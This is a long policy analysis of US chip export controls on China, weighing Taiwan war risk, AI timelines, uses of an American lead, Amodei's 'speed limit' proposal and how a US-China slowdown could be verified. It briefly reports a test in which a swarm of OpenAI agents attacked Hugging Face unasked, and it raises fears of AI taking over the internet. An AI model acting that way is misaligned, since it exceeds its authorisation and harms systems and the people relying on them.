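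However, the example's value of 25 for war rests on the unstated assumption that war would prevent American dominance. If the United States became dominant anyway, Beijing would end up with 5 points minus the 25 it lost in the war, or −20. If the chance of that outcome stayed at 50%, war would be worth only 2.5 on average, far less than waiting. War would be the better choice only if it cut the chance of American dominance from 50% to below about 11%.

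An attack on Taiwan probably couldn't stop an intelligence explosion, since American companies would keep the chips they already had. It might even lead the US government to put all its resources into military AI. Sabotaging American data centres, which Hendrycks and others discuss, would be more direct and might not require an invasion. Beijing has a strong reason to fear American dominance in this example, but a war over Taiwan would be a poor way to prevent it unless the war began years before the explosion.

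### Would Beijing reason this way?

Beijing had claimed Taiwan for nearly four decades when Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987. The Communist Party has staked much of its legitimacy on unification, and a Taiwanese move towards formal independence would probably matter far more to Beijing than any change in the supply of chips. McCallion, who works at a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, concludes that the silicon shield was never strong, because Beijing might accept enormous economic costs if it thought it was losing Taiwan for good. If so, weakening the shield can't make war much more likely. Pham and Scholten think the shield is a stronger deterrent than McCallion does, mostly because of TSMC's foreign suppliers.

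Xi also has political reasons to wait. China's economy is fragile, its armed forces have little combat experience, and corruption scandals have raised doubts about their readiness. A failed invasion could end his rule. Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China’s threats toward Taiwan* reports a warning to Congress in September 2025 that a Chinese takeover would cause a global depression, and suggests that Beijing might accept one in exchange for a lasting advantage in AI. The article offers no evidence that Chinese leaders have considered this. The depression would hurt China too, and China would lose export markets just when it needed money to build its own chip industry.

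Chinese leaders may also not expect superintelligence soon, as their refusal of most H200s suggests. In the example, if Beijing put the chance of American dominance at 10%, waiting would be worth 32, comfortably more than war. But that belief could change much faster than an army or a chip industry can, perhaps overnight after a dramatic demonstration in an American lab, though by then it might be too late for a blockade to help.

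### The controls or the lead itself?

The United States would have some lead in AI even without controls, and China might fear that lead enough to want to cut off Taiwan's exports. Controls can add to the risk of war by widening the lead and by reducing what China would lose by fighting.

The earlier example can show how these effects combine. Suppose that without controls, Beijing would lose 30 points from a war instead of 25, because the war would cut off its supply of good chips. Suppose also that Beijing would estimate the chance of American dominance at 25% instead of 50%.

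| Situation | Value of war now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| No American lead | 20 | 35 |
| American lead without controls | 20 | 27.5 |
| American lead with controls | 25 | 20 |

Without an American lead, Beijing prefers peace by 15 points. The lead that would exist without controls halves that margin to 7.5, and the controls then turn it into a preference for war by 5, so they have a larger effect than the lead. But if Beijing put the chance of American dominance at 45% even without controls, the lead alone would cut the margin to 1.5 and account for about two-thirds of the total change. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows which set of numbers is closer to its thinking, or whether it thinks in these terms at all.

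The controls also give Beijing more reason to see the American lead in AI as part of a plan to keep China weak, and to distrust any promise to share the benefits, because the United States is defending that lead by law. If the lead came only from bigger investments, Beijing could see it as a commercial advantage that might fade.

On the other hand, the controls might slow China's weapons programmes, as BIS intended, and so reduce its chance of winning a war. If the controls lowered Beijing's chance of victory from 50% to 45%, war would be worth 5 points less, enough in this example to cancel the effect of Beijing having fewer chips to lose. Supporters can also point out that China's own chip industry gives Beijing a reason to wait if it expects to catch up in the 2030s and doesn't believe in an intelligence explosion.

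Neither Powers-Riggs and Bresnick nor Pham and Scholten estimate the probability of a war or how much the controls add to it. The closest estimates are Delaney's, which concern sabotage. They imply a 42% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to disempower it and would then attack or seriously threaten American AI projects. That figure includes threats and cyberattacks, with no separate estimate for Taiwan.

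The peace since 2022 is also weak evidence on whether the controls make war more likely. If they had doubled the yearly risk from 1% to 2%, the chance of four years without a war would have fallen only from 96% to 92%. Doubling the risk would be a serious drawback of the policy, but nobody could detect it from the record so far.

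## How do timelines and takeoff speed change the verdict?

People who agree on how many chips China would have each year, with and without American controls, can still disagree about the controls because they expect AI research to be automated at different times. The verdict also depends on takeoff speed, since a fast takeoff concentrates almost all the stakes in one or two years, while a slow one spreads them over a decade or more.

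### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. With controls, China has 10% as much AI compute as the United States in 2027, and that figure rises by 7 percentage points a year because the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Without controls, China has 30% in 2027 because it can buy Nvidia's chips freely, but the figure rises by only 3 points a year because Chinese companies put less effort into replacing them. The 10% is fairly realistic, since *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American edge at about nine to one, which would give China 11%. The other three numbers are guesses.

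| China's compute as a percentage of America's | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With controls | 10 | 17 | 31 | 45 | 59 | 73 |
| Without controls | 30 | 33 | 39 | 45 | 51 | 57 |
| Benefit of controls to the United States, in points | 20 | 16 | 8 | 0 | −8 | −16 |

The controls reduce China's compute until 2032, but afterwards China has more than it would have had without them. The controls produce a 16-point gain if a fast takeoff comes in 2028 and a 16-point loss if it comes in 2036. If a slow takeoff is spread evenly from 2028 to 2036, the net effect is zero because the early gains cancel the later losses.

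Suppose someone is sure the takeoff will be fast but thinks it could come in either 2028, with probability p, or 2036, with probability 1 − p. The controls are then worth 16p − 16(1 − p) points on average, which is positive if p is above one half. Allowing for a slow takeoff brings this average closer to zero. With a 30% chance of a fast takeoff in 2028, a 10% chance of one in 2036 and a 60% chance of a slow takeoff, the controls gain only 3.2 points on average.

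An added risk of war could easily erase such a small gain. Suppose a war over Taiwan would be as bad as losing 400 points, which is 25 times what the controls gain in the best case. Each percentage point that the controls add to the chance of war then lowers their value by 4 points, so a single one turns the gain of 3.2 into a loss of 0.8. If the takeoff is certain to be fast, one added percentage point raises the break-even probability of a 2028 takeoff from 50% to 62.5%, and two raise it to 75%. With four, the controls break even only if a 2028 takeoff is certain.

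However, percentage points probably understate the effect of the controls, because the American lead depends on the ratio between the two countries' compute. The controls raise that ratio from 3 to 1 to nearly 6 to 1 in 2028, and lower it from 1.8 to 1 to 1.4 to 1 in 2036, a much smaller change. In the growth model used earlier, with a twelve-month takeoff and λ at 0.5, they would lengthen the American lead by about eight months in 2028 and shorten it by about two in 2036. If we measure the effect in months of lead and leave war aside, the break-even probability falls from a half to just under a fifth.

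All of this assumes that the lines cross. If China's figure rose by 5 points a year under controls instead of 7, they would not meet until 2037. If the controls didn't speed up Chinese chipmaking at all, both lines would rise by 3 points a year and the gap would stay at 20 points. Whether the controls help would then not depend on timelines, and only war, lost sales and other side effects would count against them. That scenario is close to the strong version of the critical-window argument. Rhodium's projections can't settle whether the lines cross, because they stop in 2030, when China still has no more compute under strict enforcement than under the lenient policy. The long-run verdict depends mostly on how much the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry, which nobody has measured.

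### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the US government, try to make assumptions like these explicit in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026). They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI. Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

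| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | What follows for controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Tighten them across the whole chip supply chain, as far as enforcement allows |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Protect compute, model weights and key staff, without an emergency programme |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time |
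| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | No specific advice; use a brief lead to block others or build defences |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Keep them to slow China, but don't hinder American sales elsewhere |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | No specific advice; give partners access and keep critical parts at home |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Less useful, and in extreme cases harmful to the spread of American systems |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | No specific advice; the contest is over whose systems the world adopts |

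The value of controls depends at least as much on how hard it is to catch up as on whether superintelligence arrives. Controls are still worth having in World 5, where superintelligence never arrives, and may be useless in World 3, where it does.

The two writers discuss export controls directly only in the four worlds where China is racing. The evidence so far suggests that the Chinese government isn't racing, which would put the present in one of the other, even-numbered worlds. But they expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence first, and they allow that it might race in secret. Because a chip rule takes a year or two to affect Chinese models, a government that waited for proof of a race would act too late. This is a reasonable argument for stricter controls than the even-numbered worlds would otherwise call for, although Sullivan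 helped make the policy he is defending.

The scheme doesn't include dates, so World 1 leads to the same policy in 2028 as in 2036, though in the worked example the controls help in 2028 and hurt in 2036. The scheme can partly account for this as a move from World 1 to World 3, because catching up becomes easier once China has enough chips of its own. That move roughly matches the point in 2032 where the lines cross, and the controls may have hastened it.

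Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to plan for the world they think most likely, guard against the most dangerous ones, and ask which policies they could reverse if they turned out to be wrong. Chip controls are only partly reversible. The US can license a chip next year that it refuses today, but it can't recover one that has been sold. But lifting controls won't make China close factories it has already built. A mistaken sale does harm sooner than a mistaken ban, so hedging favours controls for someone who expects short timelines and supports them less for someone who expects long ones.

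### Two visions, and what happens without superintelligence

A brief from the International Center for Law & Economics set out two simpler scenarios in early 2025. In its "short-term advancement" scenario, transformative AI arrives within two or three years, and controls limit how much AI China can run even if Chinese labs copy the models. In the "long-term independence" scenario, transformative AI takes ten years or more, and the controls mainly cost American companies revenue while China learns to make its own chips. The brief quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who thought the restrictions would lead China to win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term".

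The brief takes no side, but it describes a compromise from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and drop those on finished chips. In the worked example, his policy would give China more compute in 2027 and slower growth afterwards. It would suit someone who expects a takeoff in 2036 much better than someone who expects one in 2028. So timelines affect which kind of control to choose as well as how strict to be.

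In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026, Dylan Patel said he was sure that by 2030 China would make its own deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the older generation that SMIC now imports. He guessed that it might make about 100 a year, compared with hundreds at ASML, but called this "a shot in the dark". He also expected China to have working extreme ultraviolet machines by then, but not to mass-produce them. ASML took five to seven years to go from working machines to mass production. If China took as long, its chipmakers would not have large numbers of extreme ultraviolet machines until around 2035 to 2037.

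The host took this to mean that the United States wins if timelines are short and China wins if they are long. His guest, whose firm has a commercial interest in the AI boom, replied that the United States could win without AGI. American companies were investing nearly a trillion dollars in data centres that year. If the returns were good, AI revenue would pay for more compute, which would bring in more revenue, and China had built nothing on that scale. If the returns were only middling, China would have time to complete its own supply chain and could eventually produce more than the West. On this view, the outcome depends on when AI investment pays off, which could happen years before AI research is automated, or without that automation.

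### Should controls loosen if superintelligence isn't close?

The February 2026 Brookings commentary starts from Sullivan and Feldman's question about superintelligence but reaches the opposite conclusion from Sullivan, who had called the decision to sell H200s "nuts". It argues that blockading the best chips might have made sense if superintelligence had been imminent, but now mostly shuts American suppliers out of China. As evidence, it says that scaling up models had hit a wall, that the leading models had become commodities customers could hardly tell apart, and that the Chinese company Zhipu had matched American coding ability with GLM-5, using only Chinese chips.

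The claim about a wall was doubtful even then. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published two weeks earlier, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with AI 2027, a scenario they helped write in which AI automates its own development and reaches superintelligence during 2027. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which was slower than they had predicted but far from a plateau. By July they had raised the figure to about 75%. Cotra dates the doubling of Anthropic's pace that METR reported in November to October 2025, so one of the leading companies had begun to speed up some months before the supposed wall appeared.

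Revenue is a rougher check on the claim that models had become commodities. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Buyers were evidently willing to pay for something they couldn't get from free models. But part of the acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- to fourfold.

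The point about Chinese models has held up better. In American government tests, they are only months behind. In Sullivan and Feldman's scheme, easy catch-up weakens the case for controls with or without superintelligence, so the point doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is close. The commentary would have been more persuasive if it had relied on this point instead of the plateau.

Even a real plateau would not have been enough to support the commentary's conclusion that the controls should be loosened. If the lines in the worked example never crossed, the controls would still be useful in a late takeoff, and with no takeoff at all they would be less valuable but not necessarily harmful. Anyone who argues for loosening the controls because superintelligence isn't imminent also has to show that the controls strengthen China's industry or deprive the United States of something else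 of value. The commentary cites the lost Chinese market, but Beijing later kept most of the licensed H200s off the mainland, so looser rules recovered much less of that market than the commentary predicted.

### When timelines are too short for new controls

The case for the controls gets stronger the sooner automated research arrives, but only up to a point, though supporters tend to assume there is no such limit. If it arrives in 2027, most of the chips that matter are already installed or on order, and a policy on new factories or power stations can't change where they are.

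Whether export controls take effect in time depends on what the government restricts. Suppose a Chinese lab needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install a batch of chips and another 6 to 18 to develop a model on them. If the United States blocks that purchase in January 2027, the lab's new models would be affected between early 2028 and the middle of 2029. New limits on chipmaking equipment would take until about 2030 to have an effect. On short timelines, equipment limits would therefore come too late to matter, but chip limits may not.

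ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a discussion with Chris Miller and the compute researcher Lennart Heim, suggests that export controls might affect the use of AI systems before they affect training. In the early years of the controls, training a system took only around 20,000 chips, but China might not have had enough chips to serve large numbers of users.

Export controls would make a difference sooner in an intelligence explosion. A lab that already had an automated researcher, whether its own or a stolen one, could run more copies as soon as it installed more chips, without first training a new model. Refusing chip sales in early 2027 could then make a difference by the end of that year. But a takeoff in the first half of 2027 would still come too early for any new rule on sales to help. Only measures that work within weeks or months would be left, such as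 cutting off rented compute and guarding model weights.

The existing controls have been reducing China's stock of chips since 2022. Very short timelines strengthen the case for having imposed them and for keeping them now, because China could use newly purchased chips quickly. Such timelines add much less to the case for new controls.

At the other extreme, if AI progresses gradually and adds about a percentage point to annual growth, the compute edge may also matter less than supporters think. Most of the gains would go to whoever used AI best, and Chinese companies could do a lot with weaker chips. A chip that does a quarter as much work per unit of electricity costs no more to power for the same work if electricity is a quarter of the price. Owning compute would still matter, because a country that rents it abroad can lose access in a crisis. But nobody would gain a decisive advantage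 before the technology had spread. New chip controls are therefore most useful if a fast takeoff comes late enough for them to work and early enough that China hasn't replaced the chips, which in the worked example means roughly 2028 to 2031.

### Short timelines and the fear of war

Believing that timelines are short also gives Beijing more reason for preventive war or sabotage, because it expects a worse future if it waits. The worked example has assumed that the controls add the same risk of war whenever the takeoff comes. Suppose instead that they add two percentage points to that risk, but only if an intelligence explosion looks close. The controls then gain 16 − 8 = 8 points if the takeoff comes in 2028 and still lose 16 if it comes in 2036, so the break-even probability of a 2028 takeoff is two-thirds. If they add four percentage points, the gain in 2028 falls to zero, and the controls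 are not worthwhile even if a 2028 takeoff is certain.

The main danger of attack also depends on the timeline. On very short timelines it is sabotage of American data centres, because a war over Taiwan could delay automated research only if that research were still several years away. The years when new chip controls would help most, from 2028 to 2031, are therefore also years when Beijing might see an advantage in cutting off the United States from Taiwan's chips.

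China might prefer to steal what it needs. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, forecast that automated research would arrive very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that China could then probably steal the training recipe for a system that automates research, and perhaps the model weights. They conclude that AI companies should pause or slow down, because no company is on track to make such a system safe. Amodei also wants a slower pace, but with tighter controls on China. Short timelines alone don't settle which of these policies is right.

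After such a theft the United States would still have more chips, and Parrack argues that as AI improves, a compute advantage increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and manpower. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. If the United States had nine times China's compute but split it equally among four companies, each would have only 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project with all of China's chips. China would have little time to organise such a project once a fast takeoff had begun, but plenty during a slow one.

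### Which assumptions lead to which conclusions?

The table below keeps the worked example's crossing date of 2032, except in the last row.

| Automated research arrives | Takeoff | What follows for controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Fast | New limits on chip sales mostly come too late. Enforcement, rented compute and the security of model weights matter more. |
| 2028 to 2031 | Fast | The case for chip controls is at its best, unless they add much to the risk of war. |
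| 2028 to 2031 | Slow | Early gains and later losses roughly cancel. Side effects decide the matter, and equipment controls have time to work. |
| After 2032 | Fast | Chip controls have backfired by helping China to build more compute. Equipment controls may still help. |
| After 2032 | Slow | Using AI well matters more than a compute edge, and lost sales weigh more heavily. |
| Any year, if the lines never cross | Either | Controls preserve the edge throughout. Only war, retaliation and lost sales count against them. |

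Amodei's original argument belongs in the second row, and Anthropic's more confident 2026 paper in the last. The Brookings commentary assumes something like the fourth or fifth. Jensen Huang, who according to Rhodium Group plays down self-improving AI as another step in normal development, also belongs in the fifth, though he puts the crossing much earlier than 2032. A good part of their disagreement is about timing, though some of it is about China.

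### When do forecasters expect automated research?

The most detailed recent forecast is also one of those that predict the fastest progress. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this roughly as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

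They estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's finding. Most of these methods rely on data about one company, so they are less independent than they look.

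The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a short time. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he still gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the forecasters. Even his version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress as much as METR's report then implied. The group said the report was the biggest single reason for the change, and it could not confidently explain why its model had been so far off.

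This relies heavily on one report, and outsiders can't check most of its key evidence. Lorica notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work. Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration of its own in October. But Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has. Cotra describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that models from July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR lacks Anthropic's commercial reason to seem close to such a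 milestone.

Other forecasts are later. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of the top labs think superintelligence could come in three to five years, and that other researchers are more sceptical. In early 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics brief, added a few years to the lab chiefs' dates to account for their incentives, arriving at 2030 or slightly later.

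Forecasts of takeoff speed rest on less evidence than forecasts of arrival. Cotra finds that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the METR report similarly but allows that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit bottlenecks. Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had made very fast takeoffs less likely in their model to account for something they had previously ignored, the time a lab needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better method. Halstead also made a quarter of his simulated takeoffs last at least six months, to allow for delays the model leaves out.

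The disagreement over arrival dates makes only a limited difference to the worked example, in which the lines cross in 2032. Halstead's August estimates, made before the METR report, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Lambert's date of 2030 or slightly later is also before the crossing, though not by much. If the controls sped up Chinese chipmaking enough to move the crossing to 2029, Lambert's date would put the takeoff after it, while the November forecast would still put the takeoff before it.

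## What would the lead be used for, and could controls be traded for an agreement?

If automated research arrives before China can replace American chips, the controls will have helped give the United States a lead of some months or a few years. China will probably then reach the same capability on its own. Unless something lasting happens before it does, the controls will only have delayed both countries having very powerful AI. Supporters of the critical-window argument therefore need to say what the United States should do with its lead.

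### Four uses for a lead

American labs could use the lead to slow down and do safety work. This would require a law or agreement that binds all the leading companies, research that benefits from more time, and a government willing to let its advantage shrink. Beijing would probably object least to this use of the lead, though it might doubt that the slowdown was real. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Chinese state television set out two conditions before the September 2026 talks on AI, one of which was that Americans first prove that any rules work on their own companies. A slowdown at Anthropic or OpenAI that outsiders could check would help meet that condition.

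Washington could also use the lead to bargain, offering Beijing a share of the benefits or easier access to chips in return for limits on dangerous AI. It would need to have something Beijing wants and to persuade Beijing that it would keep its word. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Someone who thinks this way will suspect that an American offer is meant to manage China's decline.

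A much more aggressive use would be to stop China from reaching the same capability, through sabotage, military threats or control of the world's chips. The United States would have to act within months against a nuclear-armed state and then police it indefinitely, which would get harder as training a given model took fewer chips. Beijing would see this as an attempt to subjugate it permanently and might strike first. It might fear such an attempt even if Washington wasn't planning one. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, warns that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window.

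The remaining option is to stay ahead. Anthropic's May policy paper describes the task as largely to "avoid squandering our advantage". Staying ahead requires no new diplomacy, but it has no end date, so the controls would have to keep working through the 2030s. The option therefore depends on the strong version of the argument, in which China's chip industry never catches up. Beijing would see it as a plan to keep China in second place permanently. Bauschard asks what the United States would be ahead in, since one country could have the best models and the other more robots, factories and engineers.

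A government can combine some of these uses, but it can spend each month of lead only once.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

Amodei's recent essays come closest to a plan for using the lead to improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, unasked, during a test. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

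He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as banks sometimes do with government supervisors. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

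Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported the essay within hours, that Jensen Huang dissented, and that Washington then called the essay a hoax. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the AI race at the time and preparing to go public. A general slowdown would help preserve its position, and tight chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Both halves of the plan therefore benefit Amodei's company, although that doesn't make either of them wrong.

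Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, again rejects a complete stop and proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. The law would require them to assess risks, undergo testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also block models whose safety measures had not kept up with their capabilities. Its most novel element is a "speed limit", a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.

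Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only a 14-day wait for itself, as an experiment. During the wait, it can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better safeguards against misuse, and begun moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security. These steps cost it something, though its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

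Häggström considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes for the sake of argument that AI takes six more generations to reach dangerous levels once self-improvement takes off. The table shows the maximum delay that waits of different lengths could add over six generations.

| Wait after each new model | Most it could add over six generations |
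|---|---|
| 14 days | About 3 months |
| 60 days | About 12 months |
| 90 days | About 18 months |

The proposed law could therefore produce roughly the extra year or two that Amodei wants, while Anthropic's voluntary wait could not. In practice, all these delays would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. If the new model would double the speed of research, a 60-day wait would delay research by only 30 days, since researchers would do in 60 days with the old model what they could do in 30 with the new one. If the new model would make research only 10% faster, the same wait would delay it by five or six days. The speed limit would thus have little effect during ordinary progress and a much larger one during an intelligence explosion, when Amodei most wants to slow down.

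### How much lead can the United States spend?

Amodei notes that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so his proposed law could use up the whole lead before the sixth generation. Bauschard reports that Amodei accepts this constraint, arguing that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put it more bluntly in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." On this reasoning, chip controls provide time for safety work, either by giving the United States a larger lead or by slowing China while the United States uses up the lead it has. The obvious objection is that slowing down uses up the lead the controls were meant to protect.

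Suppose American labs have a 12-month lead, meaning Chinese labs would need 12 months at their normal pace to reach the current American level. The American labs then spend six months on safety and make no progress in capability.

| Chinese pace during those six months | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months |
| Half | 9 months |
| Stopped, under a mutual deal | 12 months |

If both countries then progress at the same speed, the lead stays the same. If American labs use their larger stock of chips to progress one and a half times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead grows by half a month each month, so it takes a year to return from 6 months to 12. Slowing to half speed for a year would shorten the lead by as much as stopping for six months.

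The middle row is harder to achieve than it looks, because new limits on chip sales take a year or two to affect models. Tightening them at the start of the pause would therefore slow China mostly after the pause ended. Cutting off Chinese labs' access to rented compute would work sooner. The labs might also slow down somewhat even without new controls, because part of their progress comes from distilling American models, and they would have fewer new ones to distill during a pause.

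The lead is probably six to eight months, so a six-month pause would leave two months at most. If strict enforcement added another six months, as in the rough calculation earlier, that would be enough for about one such pause. Someone who wants the controls for this reason should be willing to give up the extra lead. But the labs would keep what they learned during the pause, and it could make Chinese models safer too. The Center for American Progress suggests that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control, because a company that keeps a good safety technique secret leaves everyone exposed to other companies' mistakes.

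### Threatening tighter controls to get a deal

A mutual deal preserves the lead in the example, which is also why Beijing might refuse it. In the Lawfare article *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Simon Goldstein (2026) assume that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China with tighter trade limits to get a deal that binds both countries.

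The size of the threat depends on how much further Washington can tighten the controls. By Rhodium Group's figures, moving from lenient controls to strict enforcement would cut the compute available to Chinese companies in 2027 by about two-fifths, enough to matter. But Washington loses leverage when it imposes restrictions it could have threatened. The November rule on remote access imposed some of them, and no public account mentions a request for slower AI development in return. Washington still has some leverage because it can grant or refuse licences under that rule.

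The premise also limits what kind of deal is possible. If both countries slow down equally, China stays 12 months behind for as long as the deal lasts. A common ceiling would avoid this. American labs would stop at an agreed level of capability, Chinese labs would catch up, and neither side would go further without the other's consent. The United States would give up its entire lead in exchange for a halt to the race, instead of using it for a few months in which only American labs were careful. A threat might get China to negotiate sooner, but it wouldn't make China more willing to accept staying behind permanently.

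Chatham House doubts that chips give Washington much leverage, because smuggling is profitable and people will find a way around any single point of control. It would add other controls, such as limits on who can use powerful models through the cloud. It also calls Washington's recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". The doubts about smuggling and workarounds count mostly against using chips to hold China back permanently. As leverage, chips need to be valuable only until the two sides sign an agreement, and the prices Chinese companies pay for American chips show that they still value them.

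Inconsistent American policy is a bigger problem for the proposal. Beijing has to believe that Washington will tighten the controls if there is no deal and refrain if there is one, but Washington's record suggests otherwise. Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, recounts how President Trump first demanded 20% of the revenue from Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China and settled for 15%. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argues that the later H200 deal won little in return. In the October 2025 truce, which TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) calls a "freeze-for-freeze", the United States exchanged an export rule for a pause in China's rare-earth restrictions. The United States has shown that its controls are negotiable, but it has traded them for money and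 minerals. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that restricting rare earths is an easier way to loosen the controls than slowing down AI.

### Can controls be both fixed and negotiable?

Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so China's reward for cooperating would be a safer world and perhaps the benefits of American AI, rather than looser controls. One of the researchers quoted in the Global Times objected to this combination. It could still work if Chinese leaders came to fear losing control of AI as much as Amodei does. The Center for American Progress thinks they have reason to, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule, and the most likely source of such an AI is a hurried American lab.

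Washington can't offer a control as a concession if it will never lift it. Keeping China behind during the critical window requires leaving the control in place through those years, which are also when an agreement would be most useful. Even before anyone signs, offering to lift the control gives the Dutch and Japanese governments less reason to restrict their own companies, since Washington may soon trade away its own restrictions in a deal with Beijing. It also gives American companies more reason to stay ready to sell to China.

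Washington could avoid this problem by keeping its limits on chips fixed and bargaining with those on chipmaking equipment. Someone who expects automated research in 2027 or 2028 would see little risk in this concession, because new machines would add little to China's compute before about 2030. Beijing might also value it more than access to H200s, because its stated aim is to make its own chips. But nobody could take the machines back once they were sold, so if automated research came in 2033 instead, China would have the means to catch up by then. The Dutch and Japanese governments would also have to agree.

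Alternatively, the United States could keep all the controls until inspectors confirm that China is complying, and then lift them in stages. That would suit a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the two governments would have to finish negotiating before the takeoff began.

### What would a deal have to verify?

A promise to slow down does little good if the other side can break it in secret. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, and separates checks that a government can make by itself from those that need the other side's help.

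A large cluster of chips is fairly easy to find without cooperation, because one with 100,000 chips draws 150 to 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. But satellites can't show whether those chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the data centre or its records to find out. Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide that access inside American companies, but an agreement would require Beijing to accept foreigners, or people foreigners trust, inside Moonshot and DeepSeek, and Washington to accept the same at Anthropic.

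The waiting period would be especially hard to verify, because an engineer who asks a new model for help with training code leaves almost no trace outside the company. Limits on large training runs are easier to check, though they don't cover improvements labs make to existing models. Chinese state television has suggested joint testing of capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would be simpler still, but it would cover only the models each side agrees to hand over.

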